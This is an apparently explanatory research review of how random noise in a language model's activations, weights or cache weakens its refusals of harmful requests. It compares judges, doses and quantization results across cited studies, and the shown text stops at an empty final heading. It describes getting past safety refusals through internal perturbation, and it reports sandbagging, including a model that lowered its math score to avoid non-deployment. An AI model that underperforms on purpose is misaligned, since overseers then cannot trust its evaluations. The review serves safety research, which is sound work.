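# Why Language Models Stop Refusing When Random Noise Is Added to Their Hidden Activations

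## Refusal, hidden activations and random noise

Chat models are language models trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Much of the research on how refusals fail concerns the prompt, since a model may answer a harmful request if it is cleverly reworded. Refusals can also fail when the prompt is unchanged. When an experimenter adds random numbers to the vectors that a model computes while producing a reply, the model complies with some requests it would otherwise refuse, even though the numbers were not chosen to have that effect. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured compliance rates of 1–13% this way, depending on the model and the request. Without the added numbers, the models complied with none of the requests.

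Seeing why this is odd takes a little geometry, and before that a description of the vectors.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chat models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it only by adding something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the passage through one layer, for the token at position i, in two steps:

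x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attn, or attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The equations leave out normalization, which rescales the vectors that enter each part. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest score, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

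In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Its width, d, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. It is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B, which Kazei (2026) studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. A hidden activation, written h from here on, is this vector for one token at one layer.

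Elhage and colleagues point out two properties of the residual stream that matter for noise. First, anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a disturbance at layer 10 is still present at layer 20. Second, the stream has no privileged basis, so the model behaves the same if the whole space is rotated and the matrices that act on it are rotated to match. Because no single coordinate is special, noise without a preferred direction is the natural kind to try first.

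### What refusal training adds

Refusal training touches none of this machinery directly. Developers take a model that already predicts text and train it further, on example dialogues or on people's preferences between replies, until harmful requests produce refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point that these objectives put no constraint on how the network organizes refusal internally, and so give no guarantee of redundancy. Somewhere between the embedding and the first word of the reply, the network computes something that settles whether an apology or an answer comes out. No one specified where, or with how much room to spare. (Arditi and colleagues found that much of it runs along one "refusal direction", the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests.)

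### From responses to a compliance rate

Claiming that noise stops a model from refusing requires a rule for which responses count as refusals. The simplest rule is to check for phrases from a list. Arditi and colleagues compute a refusal score this way, marking any response that contains a string such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal. They also compute a safety score with a separate classifier, because phrase matching doesn't show whether a response is coherent or harmful.

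Searching for refusal phrases can miscount refusals in both directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe responses that open with a disclaimer and then comply in full. Kazei, who studied refusals of unanswerable questions rather than harmful ones, could make Qwen3-1.7B open with refusal words every time, but only about a third of those openings became refusals. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a widely used set of 100 harmful requests, compared candidate judges and found that a rule-based one agreed with the expert labels 56.0% of the time, while the three experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

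Most recent work therefore hands the request and the response to another language model, and reports

compliance rate = responses judged harmful ÷ all responses.

Many papers call the compliance rate the attack success rate. Korznikov and colleagues use Qwen3-8B as the judge and always count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. This rule is sensible for noise experiments, since enough noise makes any model's output incoherent, and incoherent text doesn't help anyone commit a crime. But it puts incoherent text in the same category as refusals, so if the compliance rate falls as the noise grows, the model may just have stopped making sense.

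People checked 100 responses that the judge, Qwen3-8B, had flagged as harmful, one per request, and disagreed with 6 of the flags. At that precision, a reported rate of 5% would be about 4.7%, a small difference. The check covered only one model. It also included only flagged responses, so it did not count harmful responses that the judge missed.

Judges in general seem less reliable. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same human-labelled responses. On the larger dataset, the best judge reached 92.3% accuracy and wrongly labelled 5.8% of failed jailbreak attempts as successful. If errors were as frequent on plain refusals, they could obscure an effect of 1–13%. The 0% baseline in *The Rogue Scalpel* is good evidence that they aren't, at least for text generated without added noise.

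Judges are less reliable on noised text, because they do worse on writing unlike what their developers validated them on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance. The HarmBench classifier, a common choice, scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified harmful requests. However, people labelled only responses that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample excluded the easy refusals that make up most of a typical noise experiment. The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the error in a compliance rate, though it is still a reason to distrust small differences between conditions. Human labels aren't exact either. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers of 40 responses reached a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict.

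The success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, perturb one layer at a time and report two rates. The first is the success rate at the most vulnerable layer. The second counts a request as broken if perturbing any one layer breaks it, which allows dozens of attempts per request. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B under random perturbation, the first rate is 0.41 and the second is 0.96.

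### The refusal boundary and the margin

For a fixed harmful request, layer and token position, the model computes an activation h. We can replace h with any other vector v of the same width d, run the remaining layers, decode greedily to the end of the reply and give the reply to the judge. This procedure defines a function f that assigns "refuse" or "comply" to every point v in d-dimensional space. Gu and colleagues similarly treat safety as an implicit two-class problem, even though the model's output is free text.

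The refusal boundary is the surface where the value of f changes. The margin m is the distance from h to the nearest point of it, or in symbols

m = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(h + δ) = comply,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the vector δ. (If no vector achieves it exactly, take the limit of ever closer ones.)

The definition specifies greedy decoding because the same activation can lead to either refusal or compliance when tokens are sampled at random from the model's probabilities, as chat services usually do. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Even with no noise added to the activations, between 18 and 28% of the prompts got a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. With sampling, f would be a probability, and we would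 have to choose a threshold, such as one half, to separate refusal from compliance.

The definition doesn't determine the boundary's shape, which could be nearly flat, curved, or in many separate pieces. It is probably somewhat ragged, because a small change in v can change an early token in the reply, and with it the rest of the reply. Under the rule above, a judge like Qwen3-8B also counts gibberish as "refuse", so a straight line out from h may enter a region of compliance and leave it again. Each layer has its own boundary in its own space, so margins at two layers are not directly comparable.

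### How big random noise is

Isotropic Gaussian noise is a vector ε whose d coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. "Isotropic" means the distribution is the same in every direction. It is usually written N(0, σ²I), as in *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021), where the noisy version of a layer's activation z is z + N(0, σ²I).

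The noise vector ε has length close to σ√d. Each squared coordinate averages σ², so ‖ε‖² averages dσ². The standard deviation of ‖ε‖² is σ²√(2d), so the standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7σ, however large d is.

If u is any fixed vector of length 1, the noise moves h in the direction of u by u₁ε₁ + … + u_dε_d. This sum is also normal with mean 0, and its variance is σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²) = σ², because the squares of u's coordinates add up to 1. Its standard deviation is therefore σ, which doesn't depend on d.

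For d = 4,096 and σ = 1, the noise vector is about 64 long but moves h by only about 1 along any direction chosen in advance, because the angle between the noise and that direction is typically about 89 degrees. Half of all draws move h the opposite way, and only about one in 3.5 million moves it more than 5 in the chosen direction.

Random noise makes models stop refusing, which is surprising if refusal depends on how far the activation lies along one direction, as the work on the refusal direction suggests. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of length 64 typically moves the activation only about 1 unit along any given direction. An experimenter who knew the refusal direction could do the same with a push of length 1, and nearly all of the noise would have no effect on refusal. Either the distance the activation must move before refusal fails is tiny compared with the length of the noise, or the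 other 4,095 components do something that the one-direction picture leaves out.

### Relative dose

The same σ can disrupt one model much more than another. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, raised σ in eight models and recorded the last value before accuracy on very easy comprehension questions fell below 95%. That value was 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, nearly seventy times as large. Part of the gap presumably comes from differences in the length of the models' activation vectors. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that the spread of activation lengths differs by layer and by model family, with Gemma models the most variable.

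The remedy is to measure the noise against the activation. The relative dose is

c = length of the added noise ÷ typical length of the activation,

which for Gaussian noise is σ√d divided by the average ‖h‖ at that layer. Korznikov and colleagues set their doses exactly so, from c = 0.25 to c = 2. Gu and colleagues rescale each perturbation until its coordinates have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the activation. The average squared coordinate equals the mean squared plus the variance, so matching both makes the two vectors equally long, and c = 1 by construction.

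At a dose of 1, the noise is as long as the activation h and nearly perpendicular to it, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long. This is a large change overall, but along a direction chosen beforehand, the same noise moves a 4,096-dimensional activation by only about 1/64 of its length, or 1.6%. Much of the disagreement about why refusal breaks is over which of these measurements matters.

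### Where the noise goes, and who chooses it

Experiments differ in where they put the noise, and the differences are larger than the shared word suggests.

Some experiments add fresh noise at every layer. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) explains that each layer then computes on values that already carry noise from the layer before. By the middle of the network, the accumulated noise has passed through many learned transformations and is no longer isotropic, although the noise newly added at each layer is. Fornasiere and colleagues add noise this way to the attention and MLP outputs at every token of a target sentence.

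Others add noise at a single layer but draw it fresh for every token, as Gu and colleagues do at each step of generation. Korznikov and colleagues draw one random vector and add it at one layer to every token in the prompt and reply, except special tokens such as the markers that open a turn.

The last two methods affect attention differently. Suppose an attention head averages evenly over 100 tokens. Independent noise on each token partly cancels, so the average moves along any given direction by only σ/10, whereas a repeated vector doesn't cancel and moves it by the full σ. The repeated vector is also a perturbation with only d numbers, while fresh noise on 100 tokens has 100d numbers and a total length ten times as great. Each method therefore has its own version of f and its own margin.

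A separate distinction concerns who picks the vector. Random noise measures how common failure is among all the directions one might go. A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging vector of a given length, and asking about it amounts to asking for the margin. The same split exists for prompts: *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) deals with random rewordings that leave the meaning alone, and uses certificates that measure distance to a decision boundary. (A certified radius, in the same spirit, is a distance within which no perturbation of any kind can change a classifier's answer.)

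Gu and colleagues compared random perturbations with perturbations of the same length along the gradient, the direction in which a small change most affects the model's output. At the most vulnerable layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate rose from 0.41 with random perturbations to 0.82 with gradient-based ones. The gradient gives only a one-step estimate of the worst direction, so the true worst case is at least as severe.

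Random trials can give only an upper bound on the margin m. If adding a random vector breaks a refusal, m is at most that vector's length. If a thousand random vectors all fail to break it, m could still be small, because in 4,096 dimensions they can all miss a short path to the boundary.

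## Gaussian noise added throughout the network

Adding noise to a single layer tests only that layer. An experimenter who doesn't know where refusal happens can add noise throughout the network instead, though this also disturbs everything else the model does. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The noise raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%, and deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, stayed largely intact.

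The reasoning result is important for interpreting the rise in harmful outputs, because enough noise ruins any model's output. Refusal is unusually fragile only if it fails at noise levels that leave other abilities intact. Testing this requires measuring compliance and ability in the same model at the same noise levels.

### One model at four doses

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, made such measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting point for a training method meant to make refusals more robust. They added Gaussian noise to the model's hidden states, with a standard deviation α times that of the activations. If the activations average about zero, α is the relative dose c at each place where noise is added. Otherwise, c is a little smaller than α.

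The doses run from 0.05 to 0.12, which looks tiny beside the 0.25 to 2 that Korznikov and colleagues used at a single layer. But noise stays in the residual stream, and the squared lengths of independent noise vectors add up. If noise enters after each of the model's 32 layers, a dose of 0.12 could accumulate to as much as 0.12 × √32 ≈ 0.68 of the activation's length by the last one. The real figure is probably lower, because activations tend to grow longer in later layers, which makes the earlier noise relatively smaller. (The estimate also ignores whatever the layers do to the noise on the way.)

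Liu and colleagues measured general ability by perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on 11 standard tasks. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. To measure compliance, they used harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and assessed the responses with the HarmBench classifier, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and a check for whether the response begins with a refusal phrase. The table also includes weight noise and rounding to four bits, which are discussed below.

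| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | Accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 8.3 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.05 | 9.6 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 12.3 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 15.9 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.12 | 22.3 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
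| Weight noise, low | 10.4 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Weight noise, medium | 13.9 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Weight noise, high | 20.8 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

All three compliance measures rise by about 10 percentage points by α = 0.08. The unmodified model's rates match 32, 25 and 40 responses out of 300, which would put the standard error on each at about two points. Chance could therefore explain part of the 3 to 4 point rise at the lowest noise level, but the rise at 0.08 is too large for that.

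At α = 0.12, the HarmBench classifier detects less compliance than at 0.10, while Llama Guard 3 detects far more.

### What garbled text does to each judge

Measures of compliance can disagree widely when a model is badly damaged. When Liu and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to four bits, its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, so its output can't have been useful. The HarmBench classifier gave this model a compliance rate of 0.00, Llama Guard 3 gave it 0.72, and the refusal-phrase check gave it 1.00.

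The two extreme scores follow from how the measures work. The HarmBench classifier checks for the requested harmful content, which gibberish doesn't contain. The phrase check counts any response that doesn't open with a refusal as compliance, including gibberish. Llama Guard 3's score is harder to explain. It probably evaluates the harmful request together with the response, and marks many exchanges as unsafe because nothing in the response resembles a refusal.

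Something similar but milder seems to happen to Llama-3-8B at the highest noise level. 56% of its responses had no refusal phrase at the start, but the HarmBench classifier labeled only 23% as harmful compliance. That gap of 33 percentage points is up from 3 without noise, and most of the increase presumably comes from responses that neither refuse nor help.

Excluding those responses gives a rough compliance rate among the readable ones, assuming that every response flagged by the HarmBench classifier lacked an opening refusal. That rate is 11% without noise and 15, 21, 27 and 35% at the four doses. The HarmBench column therefore probably dips because fewer responses were readable, not because refusal recovered.

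At this noise level, Llama Guard 3 flagged 63% of responses, but only 56% lacked a refusal phrase, so at least 7% of all responses opened with a refusal and were still flagged. Some of these may be refusals that turned into compliance partway through, and others may be Llama Guard 3's mistakes on strange text.

Gaussian noise makes outputs incoherent often enough that researchers in other areas have had to work around it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of hidden triggers that make a model change language, used Gaussian noise to erase information from activations. In 6 of 10 test cases, the outputs contained repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags, so the study repeated its core measurements with neutral words in place of the noise.

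In refusal experiments, a rise in harmful output at a high dose of noise means little unless we know how the judge treats gibberish. The 27% that Shahani and colleagues report is a maximum, so it is more exposed to this problem than a typical value would be.

### Does refusal fail before general ability?

Perplexity, accuracy and compliance are in different units, so comparing which degrades first requires a common scale. One option is to measure the share of refusal and of capability that the noise destroyed. For refusal, this is the rise in compliance divided by the share of requests the unmodified model didn't comply with. Accuracy needs a floor above zero because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. The ruined Qwen2 model scored 0.31 on the same tasks, which is a reasonable estimate of the score from guessing.

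On this scale, Llama-3-8B at α = 0.05 lost about 8% of its above-floor accuracy and 4% of its safe responses on every measure. At 0.08 it lost 20% of its accuracy and 11 or 12% of its safe responses. At 0.10 it lost 30% of its accuracy and 17, 32 or 21% of its safe responses, depending on the measure. Two of the measures show refusal falling further than accuracy, but only at the highest dose, and those two count a lot of gibberish as compliance.

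Qwen2-7B-Instruct fits the claim even less well. Noise at α = 0.10 lowered its accuracy from 0.68 to 0.63, while the compliance measures rose by 1 to 2 points. Liu and colleagues also tested the model after extra safety training had cut its HarmBench rate to 11%. The same noise then lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and left all three compliance measures within 1.5 points of their noise-free values. This weakens the objection that compliance rose so little in the first test because the model already complied with about 30% of the requests without noise, and perhaps only its firmest refusals remained.

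These results don't refute Shahani and colleagues, who measured something different. Perplexity scores a model on text that somebody else wrote, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Many standard accuracy tasks are similar, because they compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Chain-of-thought reasoning requires a long stretch of coherent writing in which one bad step can spoil the answer, so its survival is good evidence that a model still works. A noised model could get worse at picking among close answers and still reason adequately on problems it could easily solve before. One guess that would fit both papers is that accuracy on hard questions and refusal of borderline requests may both depend on small differences between scores, in which case noise would degrade both early.

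### Weight noise

Comparing activation noise with random disturbances elsewhere in a model helps separate the effects specific to activation noise from those that any damage would cause. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all of Llama-3-8B's weights. At the highest noise level, perplexity reached 20.8, close to the 22.3 reached under the strongest activation noise, yet accuracy fell only to 0.60 and the compliance measures stayed between 0.17 and 0.28.

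Activation noise and weight noise produce similar compliance rates when matched on accuracy. Strong weight noise leaves accuracy at 0.60 and activation noise at α = 0.08 leaves it at 0.61, with compliance under weight noise lower on one measure and higher on two. The perplexity comparison therefore doesn't prove that activation noise weakens refusal more, because perplexity is a poor measure for comparing different kinds of damage.

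Which ability fails first under weight noise seems to depend on the model. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved a model's weights along a random direction and tracked its scores on safety, mathematics, coding and basic knowledge. The scores stayed nearly constant up to some distance and then collapsed. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, safety scores held up over about as wide a range as basic knowledge scores, while coding scores held up over a narrower range. In a Mistral model of similar size, safety scores collapsed at a much shorter distance than basic knowledge scores.

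Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging perturbation of the same length as the Gaussian noise, and a short step in that direction ruined every ability they tested, in every model. This result is similar to the difference between random and gradient-based perturbations of activations.

### Rounding to fewer bits

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. With b bits and a range of width r, the available values lie r/(2ᵇ − 1) apart, so four bits give 15 steps. Rounding moves each number by up to half a step. If the errors are spread evenly over that interval, their standard deviation is the step size divided by √12. This roughly resembles adding noise, but the error is the same on every run and may be spread unevenly over directions.

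In Liu and colleagues' results, rounding both weights and activations to four bits has nearly the same effect as activation noise at α = 0.10. Accuracy is 0.56 with rounding and 0.57 with noise, and two of the three compliance measures match to within half a point. Rounding only the weights reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy about as much as activation noise at α = 0.05, but raised compliance by about 10 points, nearly three times as much as the noise did. This is the clearest case in the table of refusal declining more than accuracy, with the text still fluent and all three judges in agreement.

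*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format and found much larger gaps. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. All nine cases held after a second judge relabelled 11,470 of the responses. The quality measure, which scores a response's similarity to a reference text, is somewhat suspect. It rose by 8 points for the smallest Llama model after rounding, and rounding doesn't make models more capable, so the measure must reflect something besides ability.

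Kadadekar's comparison of formats with the same nominal precision is more relevant to the question of noise. A four-bit format called Q4_K_M changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in each of six models. Two other four-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ, changed it by as much as 57 and 51 points, respectively. The number of bits can't explain this difference, so it probably comes from how the errors are arranged. AWQ and GPTQ both use sample text to decide which errors matter least. If that text contains few refusals, they may protect ordinary writing by allowing larger errors that affect refusal. Gaussian noise can't be directed in this way.

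A third kind of rounding affects the key-value cache and leaves the weights unchanged. The cache stores the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens, and chat services often compress it. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven models and counted the requests that each model refused at full precision but complied with when the cache was compressed. This is a better measure than a raw compliance rate because it excludes requests that the model complied with even at full precision.

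The order in which refusals and fluency declined varied by model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at four bits, with perplexity only 3% above normal. Llama-3.1 lost 1.7% at three bits, although its perplexity had risen to 31. Gemma-2 kept refusing at three bits and above but lost 91.8% of its refusals at two. Qwen-2.5-7B lost refusals and fluency together. At six bits its perplexity was 1,803 times the normal value, so many of its "compliant" responses were probably unreadable.

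Xu and colleagues propose an explanation for cases like Mistral-7B. They assume that rounding error is equally large in all d dimensions, and that refusal depends on a few dimensions in which the activation is unusually small. If those dimensions have a hundredth of the average squared size, their signal-to-error ratio is a hundredth of the overall ratio. Refusal then fails while perplexity, which depends on all the dimensions, barely changes. The argument is valid and would also apply to isotropic Gaussian noise. But they chose the factor of 100 to 1,000 because it would account for the observed gap, so the gap isn't evidence for the explanation. A model like Llama-3.1, which loses its fluency first, would require different assumptions.

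They also describe an effect specific to rounding. A few coordinates of a model's vectors take much larger values than the rest, and these are called outlier channels. When all coordinates share one set of steps, the outliers determine the step size. At four bits, a coordinate with a fifteenth of the outliers' range has to fit into a single step. If refusal depends on such small coordinates, rounding erases it. Giving each coordinate its own scale restored most refusals in some models and far fewer in others, which suggests that the information refusal depends on is stored in different places in different models.

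In the same study, the model Yi-9B at two bits complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, while its refusals of safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. The increase in both errors shows that Yi-9B had lost much of its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than simply becoming more compliant. Most noise experiments test only harmful requests, so they can't distinguish this loss from a drift towards compliance.

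Refusal fails before general ability in some models under some disturbances. Mistral models lose refusal first under weight noise and under two kinds of rounding. The activation-noise results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B don't show this, at least when general ability is measured by task accuracy.

### Abilities that noise restores

Noise clearly damages a trained or instructed behaviour more than the underlying ability in one setting, sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied some models instructed to answer wrongly and others that were "password-locked", meaning trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They added Gaussian noise to the weights at a hundred levels, with five random seeds, and divided the best score under noise by the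 score without it.

Picking the best of so many attempts makes some improvement likely for any model, so the comparison with ordinary models is essential. Under the same procedure, ordinary models improved by at most 14%, and usually by less than 6%. Sandbagging models often improved by 50% or more, and in one case about tenfold.

Some of this effect may be trivial on multiple-choice tests. A model that tries to answer wrongly can score below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so noise that only randomizes its choices will raise its score. Grade-school math problems with free-form answers avoid this problem. On those problems, the ratio was 1.8 for an instructed Llama-3-8B and 5.0 for a password-locked DeepSeek model, compared with 1.1 and 1.0 for the corresponding controls, though the standard errors are large. Gibberish can't inflate these scores as it can a compliance rate,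 because wrong or unreadable answers earn nothing.

The effect also appeared without an instruction to underperform. In one test, Mistral Large came across a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, and its score dropped. Adding noise restored what Tice and colleagues describe as the model's full performance.

In both refusal and sandbagging, the model could write the answer but has learned not to, so these results make it more plausible that untargeted noise can weaken the tendency to withhold the answer more than the ability to write it. They don't establish how often this happens. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small reproduction with another model and dataset, recovered the hidden ability for only some random seeds.

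## One random vector added at every token, and noise tested layer by layer

When noise is added at every layer, an experimenter can't tell at which layer refusal fails, and the actual amount of noise is hard to state because noise from earlier layers accumulates. Adding noise at a single layer avoids both problems. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues did this with 1,000 random directions and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

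### 1,000 vectors and 100 requests

Each vector is a sample from a Gaussian distribution, rescaled to length 1 and then multiplied by c times the average activation length at the chosen layer. The 1,000 vectors therefore differ only in direction. In the main runs, the vector was added a third of the way up the network, at every ordinary token of the prompt and the reply. Decoding was greedy, so the vector was the only source of randomness.

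Testing each of 1,000 vectors on the same 100 requests gives 100,000 responses, and the compliance rate is the share in which the model complied. It was 0% before any vector was added. With so many responses, the average has very little sampling error. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 requests and from the judge, Qwen3-8B, which marks incoherent text as safe.

### The revised dose

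The paper's two versions report quite different compliance rates. In the first, from September 2025, the overall rate was 17% for Llama3-8B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the second, from February 2026, it was 4.6% for Llama3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Korznikov and colleagues also lowered the range in the abstract from 2–27% to 1–13%.

The main difference is the dose c, the length of the noise vector relative to the activation h. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to h, so adding it makes the activation about √(1 + c²) times as long. Later parts of the network rescale the vectors they receive, which shrinks the original signal to about 1/√(1 + c²) of its strength. The table gives this fraction for each dose, along with the angle by which the noise rotates the activation.

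| Version | Model | Dose c | Angle turned | Original signal after rescaling | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Llama3-8B | 2.0 | 63° | 45% | 17% |
| September 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 56° | 55% | 10% |
| February 2026 | Llama3.1-8B | 0.75 | 37° | 80% | 4.6% |
| February 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 27° | 89% | 3.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B is a better guide to the dose's effect than the Llama rows, which differ in model as well as dose. Qwen's rate fell by a little over 60% when the dose fell by two-thirds.

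At high doses, repeating one vector at every token causes another kind of damage by making the tokens' activations more alike. If two tokens have activations that are equally long and perpendicular, their cosine similarity is 0, where 1 would mean they point the same way. Adding the same vector to both raises their similarity to c²/(1 + c²), which is 0.8 at c = 2.0 but only 0.36 at c = 0.75.

The judge was told to count gibberish as safe, so the 17% isn't an artifact of gibberish. But the model has lost more than half the strength of its own signal at that layer. Almost any learned behaviour might fail in that state, so its failure to refuse isn't very informative.

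At the revised dose, the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, falls by under 1%. This is the comparison that the noise-everywhere experiments on Llama-3-8B couldn't supply, because there accuracy fell about as fast as refusal. To put the two losses on a common scale, suppose a model answers two-thirds of the questions correctly and would get a quarter right by guessing. Losing one point costs it about 2.4% of its score above guessing, while Llama3.1-8B lost 4.6% of its refusals. Refusal does fail first here, though not by a huge margin. (MMLU asks only for a choice among four answers, so it is a weak test of whether the model can still write at length. The judge's rule about incoherent text covers some of that gap.)

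A small control experiment gives another reason to put more weight on the lower-dose results (4.6% and 3.8%) than on the higher-dose ones (17% and 10%). Kazei, working with refusals of unanswerable questions, tried three random directions of matched length. None had any effect at a dose below the activation's length. Above it, one of the three made the model give wrong answers to 16 of 30 questions, and Kazei concluded that such doses "can act by magnitude alone". Three directions are too few to estimate a rate, however, and refusing an unanswerable question may work differently from refusing a harmful one.

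### Why compliance falls again at higher doses

More noise doesn't always produce more compliance. In the 2025 version, Korznikov and colleagues varied the noise strength, c, on a single request, testing 1,000 vectors at each strength. Falcon3-7B complied most often at c = 1.0, 4% of the time, and less often at higher strengths. Llama3-8B complied most often at c = 2.0, the highest strength they tried, 8% of the time.

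The measured rate of unsafe responses can fall while refusal keeps getting weaker, probably because the judge counts incoherent text as safe. The HarmBench scores for Llama-3-8B probably dipped at the strongest noise for the same reason.

A peak in the curve therefore mostly marks the dose at which a model's writing becomes incoherent. Falcon3-7B's lower peak is poor evidence that it refuses more firmly than Llama3-8B, because it may just lose coherence sooner. Comparing models at their peak doses has the same flaw. A fairer test would compare their compliance rates at doses that reduce ability equally, for example by one point of MMLU accuracy.

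Being larger doesn't seem to protect a model much. In the 2025 version, random vectors made Llama3-70B comply with about a quarter of the requests, compared with 17% for the 8B model.

### Layers and kinds of request

In the same single-request test, compliance depended strongly on which layer the vector was added to. For Llama3-8B, it peaked at layer 15 of 32 and dropped sharply in late layers. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal behavior forms in the middle of the network.

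That reading is plausible, but late layers would look robust in this experiment even if refusal depended on them as much as on any others. Noise added at layer 15 passes through 17 more layers, any of which might turn it into a coherent change of behaviour. Noise added near the end passes through few layers before reaching the token scores, so it is more likely to produce stray words.

A profile from one request also needs support from other evidence, because compliance rates vary a lot between requests. At c = 2.0, Llama3-8B complied in 8% of trials on the test request and 17% of trials across all 100 requests. Its rate was 27% for malware and hacking, 8% for sexual content and 6% for requests for bad expert advice. The 100 requests fall into ten categories, so one or two unusual requests could change a category's rate considerably.

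Some of the spread between categories may also come from the judge. Its instructions let it mark a reply to a coding request as harmful only if the reply contains working code, while the standard for advice is vaguer. Korznikov and colleagues found some compliance in every category, and that finding is probably more reliable than the ranking.

### Features do about as well as random directions

The study mainly examined activation steering, in which a developer adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and used random vectors as a baseline. Steering vectors often come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, match a recognisable topic. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features from an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained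 on layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B.

On the one request tested, features produced compliance rates 2 to 4 percentage points higher than random vectors did with the same model, layer and dose. With 1,000 trials of each kind and rates near 5%, the standard error of the difference would be about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap near 4 points. The gap may differ on other requests.

The results on all 100 requests don't show whether features or random vectors are more harmful, because the 2025 version tested them in different models and at different layers. Features gave 11% in Llama3.1-8B, while random vectors gave 17% at an earlier layer of Llama3-8B. In the revised abstract, Korznikov and colleagues weaken their original claim and describe the harmful potential of features as "comparable" to that of random vectors.

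The strongest features had harmless labels, such as "brand identity". If features and random vectors do about equally well, a feature's effect on refusal probably comes mostly from displacing the activation and has little to do with the feature's meaning. Other kinds of steering vectors can behave differently. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors from traits such as sycophancy, and a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety in five of six models.

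### 353 features or 668?

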